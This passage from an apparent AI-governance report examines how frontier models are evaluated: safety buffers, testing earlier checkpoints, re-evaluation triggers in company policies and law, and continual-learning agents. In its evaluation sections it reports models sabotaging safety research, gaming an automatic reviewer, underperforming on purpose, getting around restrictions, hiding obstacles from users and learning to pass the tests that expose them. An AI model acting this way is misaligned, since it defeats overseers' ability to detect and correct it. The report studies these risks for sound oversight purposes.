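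The shortage of failure data is probably the most serious difference. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with US aviation, where the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the limit on the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. No regulator could check today whether an AI model met a comparable limit. If 30 models had been released without a catastrophe, and we treated them as equivalent trials, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe per release is below about 10%. But the releases aren't equivalent trials, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

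In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed models of causes, while AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer also describes hidden failures, such as a stuck emergency valve that nobody notices until a fire. Unlike steel, an AI model can learn what its inspectors are looking for, so training it against the tests that reveal its bad behaviour may teach it to pass those tests and turn a visible failure into a hidden one.

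Engineers are used to parts that change in service, much as AI capabilities can grow after testing. For small aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a special factor for parts that are likely to deteriorate before their normal replacement or whose strength is uncertain. Mechanics also inspect such parts at intervals. AI developers likewise combine a buffer with repeat assessments, but laboratories can measure patterns of metal fatigue in advance, while an improvement in scaffolding may depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

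Researchers began applying these ideas to machine learning well before capability thresholds were a concern. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, systems that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) found counterparts for all four. Their safety reserve limited how much worse a model could do than the best possible model when real conditions differed from its training data. That margin covers prediction errors, but not a system that becomes more capable than its testers found. The other groups apply more easily to capability growth. For example, stopping training when an alarm sounds is a way of failing safely.

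Software safety is a closer precedent for capability buffers than bridge building. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that hardware safety relies on measured rates of random failure, while software safety relies on development methods that become more rigorous as the required level of safety rises. An AI developer that can't justify a precise buffer could do something similar. The closer a model's last score was to a threshold, or the worse the harm beyond it, the more elicitation and independent testing the developer would have to do before relying on the remaining distance.

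## Can testing an earlier checkpoint stand in for the released model?

Extra testing helps only if its results apply to the model that customers get, and testers often work on an unfinished version. Assessing a model close to a threshold can take a couple of weeks, and trials with human participants can take longer, but engineers may keep training the model until shortly before release. To test the exact weights it will release, a developer has to finish training and then delay the release. The usual compromise is to test an earlier checkpoint and argue that the result also applies to the released model.

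Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It adjusted the training several times after staff saw early versions take reckless actions. The experts and trial participants who tested how much the model could help with biological weapons used an earlier snapshot, because their work took longer than automated tests. Outside researchers who tested its ability to do AI research also used an early snapshot, and Anthropic treated their results as a lower bound because they had so little time for experiments. Andon Labs, which has models run simulated vending machine businesses, tested an earlier version too, and Anthropic said it regretted being unable to provide the final one.

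Testers could avoid the problem by waiting for the release. A later review can still find flaws, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. The UK's AISI was in this position with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it did not get before the release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### The 2025 dispute

Testing earlier checkpoints became controversial in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also objected that the company tested checkpoints and then updated them, and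 called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. The first claim is easy to check in principle, since a developer can run the same tests on both versions and publish the scores. Without those scores, the claim's plausibility depends on what the developer changed between the checkpoint and the release.

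| Late change | What the system can do | What an ordinary user gets |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Usually more | Usually more |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | About the same | Less, unless the user gets around the refusals |
| New tools or more inference compute | More, with the same weights | More |
| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | About the same | More or less, depending on the instructions |
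| Filters that block requests or answers | The same | Less, unless the user gets past the filters |

Refusal training and filters mostly hide capabilities, and someone who steals the model or attacks it skillfully may be able to recover them. A test run before these safeguards are added is therefore still a useful measure of what the model can do, but a poor measure of how well the released model is protected. Further reinforcement learning is more worrying because it can add skills that no one has tested.

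Even with identical weights, a model's capability can differ between settings. GPT-5's Pro setting runs the same model as the standard reasoning setting, but with additional parallel computation. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the standard setting's safety results as strong proxies for Pro and did not repeat the tests there. That was reasonable for testing whether the model refuses requests, but less so for testing capability, since parallel attempts can raise scores considerably.

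### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on both of its cyber ranges (simulated networks), The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower simulates an organisation that runs industrial equipment. AISI published the first results in April 2026 and reported on the newer checkpoint in May.

| Range | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
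| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 6 of 10 attempts completed |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts completed |

The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The table makes the difference between the checkpoints look more certain than it is. If the two were equally good at The Last Ones and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. On Cooling Tower, the figure is about 11%, assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts. The newer checkpoint did better on both, so the model probably improved, but the samples are too small to show by how much.

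Anthropic's system card overstates what an early failure shows. An unnamed outside tester, whose ranges closely resemble AISI's, found that an early snapshot could not complete the industrial range. The card correctly calls the tester's results a lower bound, but then describes the size of the model's improvement as "bounded" by that failure. If the tester was AISI, a newer checkpoint of the same model passed the supposed bound within weeks.

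Both checkpoints also went by the same name. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for giving the model to cyber defenders, says "Mythos Preview" completed both ranges but does not mention that AISI had tested two versions. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the Mythos Preview in their study is the newer checkpoint, so their curves and AISI's April results describe different models. None of these accounts identifies the checkpoint that Anthropic's partners were using, so it is unclear which results describe the released product.

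An earlier checkpoint can behave worse than a later one. In another outside test, researchers placed Mythos Preview partway through a task where it appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, to see whether it would continue. The earlier of two checkpoints continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found that the most severe reckless actions all came from earlier versions. Testing an earlier checkpoint could therefore overstate how badly the released model behaves, even while understating how well it can hack.

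### Eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The substitution worked much better for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all the variants it tested used the same underlying checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards.

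One test consists of requests to help get genetic sequences past the software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The variant sometimes substituted a harmless sequence and still helped with the evasion, but SecureBio warned that such help could also work for harmful sequences. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a revised variant that refused every request. For the variants with full production safeguards, the filters had blocked every request throughout.

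SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step change in biological capability. The four variants scored about 59% to 62% on a test of practical virology, roughly three points above the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. A "railfree" variant, with no filters or trained refusals, scored 69.8% on the DNA screening test, compared with 72.8% for the railfree GPT-6 Astra.

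SecureBio had to test both the early and production variants to reach these conclusions. If it had tested only the production version, the filters would have hidden the model's weak refusals, which matter if an attacker gets past the filters or a trusted customer has them switched off. Stopping after the early variant would have meant reporting a weakness that OpenAI had since fixed. There were only seven days between the launch candidates and the final report, but that was enough to repeat the tests that had gone wrong.

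### When is a substitute good enough?

Anthropic combined three methods in its chemical and biological tests of Mythos Preview. It ran automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score for each test. It also tested a helpful-only version, the equivalent of SecureBio's railfree variant. Finally, it used the automated scores to argue that the snapshot in the slow human trials was about as capable as the released model.

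Taking the highest score across snapshots guards against relying on one that happens to be weak at a particular skill. It also errs on the cautious side, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five snapshots each have a true success rate of 30%, the highest of their scores on a 100-task test will average about 35%. The method fails if important training takes place after the last snapshot, or if the same faulty prompt or tool lowers all their scores. Mythos Preview's best score on evading DNA screening was lower than those of two older Claude models. That may have been a real weakness, or a fault of this kind may have affected every snapshot.

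Testing a model without trained refusals is the best way to stop safety training from hiding its capabilities. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had one week, two checkpoints and no "railfree" version, meaning one without trained refusals. The filters were off, but the model refused so many of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. For the next major model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compared two versions of the same checkpoint. The launch candidate refused the DNA screening task, while the railfree version found a way past one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. The method would be inconvenient in practice.

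A railfree version can't show whether the finished product will refuse, and it is a poor substitute if the developer makes it from an old checkpoint or damages the model's skills while removing its refusals. SecureBio therefore follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testers. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the released configuration, as well as versions without safety training, and discloses which ones it used for each test. But testers still rely on the developer to tell them which snapshot best represents the release. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on the one the developer described as the representative launch candidate.

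Anthropic's third method is a bridging test, in which the developer runs a short set of tests on both the old checkpoint and the final model. If the scores match, the developer assumes that the slow trials would also have given the same results for the final model. This is the most practical of the three methods because automated tests take days, but it is also the easiest to do badly.

One reason is that noise can hide a difference between the two versions. Suppose the developer in the invented hacking example assesses an early checkpoint in depth, then gives both it and the final model 100 short tasks, and each completes 30. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from the final model being 13 points worse to it being 13 points better. The buffer was 20 points, so the final model could have used up more than half of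 it despite the matching scores. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,800 tasks. Running the same tasks several times on both versions also helps, and takes less work than writing new ones.

A bridging test is also useless if both versions get nearly everything right. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The model solved all of them in each of ten trials, so those challenges could not have shown any later improvement.

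The third weakness is that testing on short tasks can miss improvements on long ones, since a small gain on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. A good bridging test therefore includes some of the long tasks from the original assessment, even if only a few. The developer should also decide beforehand how large a difference would make it repeat the slow trials, because once it has a launch date it will be tempted to treat any difference as small.

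SecureBio's figures give a reason to compare the versions directly. The newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on a test of highly specialised biology. Two months later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score of roughly 59%. Refusals can explain less than half of the gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores, since the checkpoint refused only 4.9% of the questions. The rest might come from a later version of GPT-5.5 or from changes in the test set-up, and readers can't tell which without a bridging test.

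### Forecasting a model that is still in training

Developers also test models during pretraining, long before they have a launch candidate, to judge whether the finished model is likely to need deeper tests or stronger security. The Frontier Model Forum calls these early measurements leading indicators. They include benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and some developers have begun to display them on live dashboards. If the numbers depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models, testers can investigate at once. A surprisingly low result may also deserve attention, because it could mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

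Some forecasts of this sort have worked well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss, and its success on part of a programming benchmark, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The report says other abilities remained hard to predict.

Forecasting dangerous capabilities is harder because much of the improvement comes after pretraining. A developer could assume that post-training will help as much as it did last time. Suppose the previous model solved 10% of a set of tasks after pretraining and 40% after post-training. Its odds of success rose from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. If the new model solves 20% after pretraining, its odds are 1:4, and multiplying them by six gives a forecast of 60%. But if the developer has improved its reinforcement learning and the factor is now 12, the finished model will solve 75%.

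Testing a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining adds another uncertainty. Engineers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which often produces an improvement that earlier checkpoints don't show. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes the science of capability prediction as nascent and says that extrapolating from early checkpoints is difficult.

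A rough forecast can be enough to justify precautions. Early signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable led Anthropic to hold its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring all work by Astra agents for risky actions, including during training and evaluation. Neither precaution required an accurate prediction of the model's final score, but deciding to release either model without stronger safeguards would have.

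## When should a released or updated model be assessed again?

A developer needs a rule for deciding when a released model's assessment is no longer good enough and must be repeated. The rule specifies a re-evaluation trigger, which can be a date, a set rise in measured capability, a change to the model or product, or an event outside the company. Most developers combine several triggers because each one misses some cases.

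### What each trigger catches

A calendar trigger requires a new assessment on set dates, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it can pick up a slow rise in what outsiders do with a model. Anyone can also check whether a report appeared on time. But it does not catch a change between those dates until the next assessment. In the invented hacking example, a test on 1 July would have put the model at 39%, just below the alert threshold. The scaffold that raised it to 45% appeared later that month, and a developer on a six-month schedule would not have tested again until January.

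A capability trigger calls for a new assessment when a model performs noticeably better than the last one assessed. This is the change that matters most, but it has to be measured, and a trigger that relies on a poor measure can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's old 4× rule missed the jump in coding ability with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way. Measurement worked better with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first judged that the model might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and concluded that it did. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and it needed stronger safeguards.

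With a change trigger, the developer reassesses whenever it alters the weights, tools, token limits, filters or access. It can test a new version before customers get it, but it won't learn about scaffolds that other people write. Small changes can also add up. Six updates that each add 3 points use 18 points of a 20-point buffer, though none looks important alone. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, not with the one just before it.

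Outside events that can trigger a new assessment include accidents, misuse and new elicitation methods. When Project Zero published Naptime, for instance, anyone relying on GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score had a good reason to test again. Discovering that an old test was faulty can also be a trigger. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's published scores on a medical benchmark because someone had misconfigured the test. Event triggers can come too late, because attackers rarely publish their methods and an incident may be the first sign that a model has become dangerous.

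### Anthropic's reports and its internal models

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models on public release at a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication, and some that only staff use. Anthropic does not publish one with each new model. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model in two situations:

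- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model used by staff could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, either from automated research or from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

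The comparison with all previously analysed models is good because a series of small improvements counts as one large one until Anthropic publishes a new analysis.

Internal models need their own trigger because a company can use a model to build its successor months before customers see the first model. Anthropic's risk reports must at least cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. The rest of the rule has narrowed. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The July version counts only risks from misalignment and automated research, and compares them with the risks of models in earlier reports. A thief could still steal an internal model that is unusually good at biology, even if a company may reasonably worry less about its own staff making biological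 weapons.

The 30 days also run from the company's determination, not from the day staff start using the model. Without that determination, a model could be in use for about seven months before a risk report covers it. This could happen if Anthropic started using the model the day after a report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later, and published the next one six months after that. If the model does belong in the next report, Anthropic has to explain there how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Because this explanation comes after the decision, it can help Anthropic learn from a mistake but not prevent it.

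### OpenAI's stages and exemptions

A test just before release is too late for the most serious capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so the company has to look for Critical capabilities during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

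Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The company now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. This is a change trigger based on who can use the model, and it applies before more people get access. But a released model has no later stage to enter, so the reviews don't cover capability growth after release. OpenAI has also automated one event trigger at the research stage. It trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes. That trigger concerns containment, though, and a model can become much better at biology without connecting to a network.

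OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, covers the reassessment of models already on sale. OpenAI will reassess a model sold in the EU and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents.

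Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

The exemption for a coming model could apply very often. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026 and updated them on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The gaps were 15, 19 and 22 days. Not all of these models were stronger than the one before, but a company that released a stronger model every three weeks could skip the six-monthly update indefinitely. Each new model would get its own report, while customers kept using the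 older models with better scaffolds.

OpenAI may also run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. The company could use the results to decide when a full assessment is necessary, but unfortunately the tests are optional.

Under the third version of its framework, Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

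### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific than OpenAI's summary of it. Signatories must update a model report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute, if these materially change the model. Incidents involving similar models also count, as do advances in testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. A developer that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The six-monthly update and its exemptions also come from the Code.

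California's law, SB 53, mostly concerns disclosure. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define how much modification is substantial, but large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they also have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the use of unreleased models.

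New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. The main difference for retesting is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

### The October update of GPT-6

OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Sol and Luna is an example of a quick reassessment. The two models are faster and cheaper than Astra and were trained with similar methods, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. When they launched in September, OpenAI described them in an appendix to Astra's system card. On 7 October it released an updated Sol to paying ChatGPT users and an updated Luna to everyone else, with their own system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

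鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the models kept safety improvements developed for Astra and that OpenAI updated the safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. OpenAI then retested the models on refusals, attempts to talk them out of their rules over several turns, hidden instructions in documents, health advice and false statements. It also checked whether they obeyed restrictions and whether they concealed obstacles from users.

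| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, October |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biological and chemical threats | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Safe responses to biological and chemical requests with both good and bad uses | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Exploited a badly configured automatic reviewer | 0.3% | 0% |
| Got around restrictions despite a warning, at maximum reasoning | 34% | 28% |

OpenAI rated both models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but not for AI self-improvement. These were the same ratings as for GPT-5.6, so it kept the same safeguards.

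Retesting mainly for safety was sensible, since most of the described changes were to safety training. But the comparisons 鲍 gives are with GPT-5.6, not with the September versions of Sol and Luna. ChatGPT users can see from them how the new product differs from the old one, but an assessor can learn very little about what the October update changed.

The shared rating also covers a wide range of capability. Sol and Luna are both rated High, but Sol scored 82.6% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and Luna scored 44.7%. A developer that reassesses a model and reports only "still High" has not revealed how much of the buffer below Critical is left, and Astra had already shown that a GPT-6 model could reach Critical.

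The settings used in a retest matter as much as its date. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in the product, because most people use those, and its capability tests at the highest. The capability results give a lower bound on capability, though OpenAI described them as an upper bound. Its own governance framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

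### One new scaffold under every rule

Suppose a developer tested a model with a limit of 5 million tokens per task and now wants to sell the same weights in a new product. The product's scaffold keeps notes and retries failed commands, and its limit is 50 million tokens per task. If someone reran the hacking test from the earlier example, the score would be 45%, up from 30% and above the alert threshold of 40%. The table applies each company's rule to this case as if the product were that company's own.

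| Rule | Would the update trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk report every three to six months | Yes, but possibly seven months later |
| Anthropic: release of a "significantly more capable" model | Only if Anthropic counts the same weights in a new scaffold as a new model |
| Anthropic: riskier internal model | Only if staff use it and Anthropic finds significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research |
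| OpenAI: review between stages | Probably not, because the model is already public |
| OpenAI: basis for accepting risk undermined | Yes, if OpenAI judges that the new product materially increases risk |
| OpenAI: six-monthly decision | Yes for its most capable models, but an exemption may rule out an update |
| OpenAI: lighter tests | Possibly, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Google: later version of a model | Only if Google finds meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
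| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the change is material, and before the product goes on sale |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the developer considers the model substantially modified |

The old effective-compute intervals would not have caught this update either, since they measured pretrained models and the weights are the same.

Only rules that set a fixed schedule are certain to trigger a reassessment, and they trigger it late. The EU Code fits the case best because it names both extra tools and extra inference compute. Most of the other answers depend on whether the update has made the model materially more capable or more dangerous, which the developer can't know without testing. If it doesn't test, it has no evidence of a material change and so, by its own reading, isn't required to reassess the model.

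A short, mandatory test of every new scaffold or token limit would remove this circularity. It could run the hacking tasks from the last full assessment with the new product's own tools and limits. The alert threshold would then apply to the 45% score before launch.

If a hobbyist had written the scaffold instead, rules about the developer's own releases would not apply, because the developer would have changed nothing. The EU Code could still require an update if the developer learned of the scaffold and had reason to think it undermined the earlier results. Otherwise, the model would not be reassessed until its next scheduled assessment.

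### Do safety scores carry over to a new scaffold?

The hypothetical update might also weaken the model's safeguards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models that behave well when questioned directly behave equally well inside an agent. The study scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

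Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In another scaffold, several copies of the model worked together. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies and combined their answers.

Averaged over all models and tests, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered safety scores by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no change. Map-reduce lowered them by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. On average, then, the popular conclusion that safety scores do not carry over to a new scaffold held for only one of the three scaffolds in this study.

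The averages poorly predict how any particular model will change. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer could not have predicted from one model's result whether the other's score would rise or fall.

Part of the map-reduce effect probably comes from the test format. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies working on the parts treated it as an open-ended question. Removing the options can change a score by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. On matched questions, for example, the rate of non-sycophantic answers was 19.6 points higher in the open-ended format. Gringras scored the two formats with different methods, so these gaps reflect how safety was measured, not a change in the model's underlying safety.

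The study is limited as evidence about severe harm because it did not test weapons or cyberattacks, and Opus 4.6 both helped build the test software and was one of the models tested. But it supports a narrow rule that developers should test each model in every scaffold it will be sold in. This takes a modest amount of testing. If a model gives safe answers 75% of the time, about 600 questions in each scaffold would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 7.3 percentage points. Developers should also keep the scoring method fixed, since Gringras found that a simple keyword-based score for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

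### Who decides what is significant?

Almost every rule in the table depends on a word like "significantly", "materially", "substantially" or "meaningfully", and the developer, which wants to release a product, is the first to decide what that word covers. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year but limits it to procedure. The reviewer can check that an analysis appeared within 30 days of a determination, but not whether the company should have made the determination sooner.

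Anthropic concedes part of this criticism. It writes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide who has to provide an analysis and whether it is adequate.

One argument against precise numbers is that they have worked poorly in practice. Anthropic found that fixed testing methods became outdated as research moved on. It also admits in its public log that, in one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer its policy called for, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A number that testers can't measure gives outsiders a false sense of precision.

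This is a good argument against making a single number the whole rule, but a much weaker one against using a number as a minimum. The 4× interval measured the wrong thing, and Anthropic's accompanying calendar rule could catch what it missed only at the next scheduled date. A developer could promise a full assessment whenever the score on a short test of dangerous skills rises by 5 points, and remain free to order one for any other reason. If that threshold went out of date, the developer could still use its judgement to decide when an assessment was needed.

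The test would need enough tasks to distinguish real gains from chance. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 30%, an unchanged model would score at least 5 points higher on a second run about 22% of the time, and a real rise of 10 points would fail to set off the trigger almost as often. With 1,000 tasks, both error rates fall to about 1%. These companies can easily afford automated tests of that size. The developer would need to replace the tasks as models approach full marks, and to publish the old and new results side by side so that nobody could reset the count unnoticed.

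California's law can make such a promise binding, because the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its published framework. But developers write their own definition of a substantial modification, and the risk of penalties gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep it vague. A regulator that wanted earlier retesting could start by requiring the definition to include at least one numerical threshold.

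## How can systems that keep learning after release be assessed?

Rules about modifications work best when someone changes a product on a known date. An AI agent that learns from its work changes a little with every task, and two customers who start with the same agent can end up with agents that differ in ability.

### Notes and weights

An agent can learn by storing things it will read later, such as notes, reusable procedures ("skills") or past solutions. It can also learn by updating its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, covers both with one formula:

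(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, s is what it has stored outside them, e is its latest experience and U is the procedure for learning from that experience. If the weights are frozen, learning changes only s.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system of notes. The store of notes starts empty. When a task arrives, such as finding an order on a shopping website, software searches the store for notes from similar tasks and adds the closest matches to the model's instructions. After the model attempts the task, a language model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then turns the attempt into new notes about strategies that worked or mistakes to avoid, which the model can use in later tasks. In one test the judge was right only about 73% of the time, but the system did about equally well when the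 researchers varied the judge's accuracy between 70% and 90%.

At least one commercial product updates its model's weights from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service, collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning and releases the new checkpoint if tests find that it is not noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

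Deployed systems more often learn by storing experience than by updating their weights. *Continual Learning Exam* lists Claude Cowork and Codex as current products with built-in routines for memory and skills. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes most deployed agents as having fixed weights that developers rarely update, partly because every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. Weight updates may become more common if services like the one proposed in *CLaaS* (2026) are widely adopted. That service would collect an agent's live interactions through an ordinary chat interface and train the model on them.

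### How much do agents gain from experience?

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or correcting queries to one database. They scored the agent's 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. They repeated the experiment with five task orders.

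| What the agent carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from self-distillation (imitating a better-informed copy of itself) | 27.1% |
| Weight updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of successful attempts | 49.4% |
| Records of successful attempts and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Records of successful attempts raised the agent's average success rate from 15.6% to 53.2% in a simulated laboratory, but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on the database. These averages include the first tasks, when the agent had few records to draw on, so by the end of the sequence it may perform better than these averages. But gains after release may be smaller, because few customers would let an agent try every task 16 times and tell it which attempts had worked.

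Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested stronger models on six kinds of work, including software engineering and sales forecasting. They ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every task, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. The highest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view. More elaborate memory did not help. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 8.6% with the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost over three times as much to run.

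In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system completed 47.7% of the levels, but that figure includes what the model could already do before it learned anything. Subtracting the fresh-start score, which is the system's score without earlier experience, makes the result useful to an assessor because it isolates what experience added.

Even minimal feedback can produce a large gain. *Learning on the Job* reports that an agent with frozen weights reached 1.6 times the baseline success rate when it was told only whether each attempt had worked, and 2.6 times when it was also given the correct solutions to tasks it had failed. Part of the larger gain presumably comes from recalling those solutions.

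Much of what agents learned in these experiments was specific to their environment, such as the layout of one database. That knowledge may be useless elsewhere, but an attacker who spends weeks inside one company's network needs this kind of detail.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

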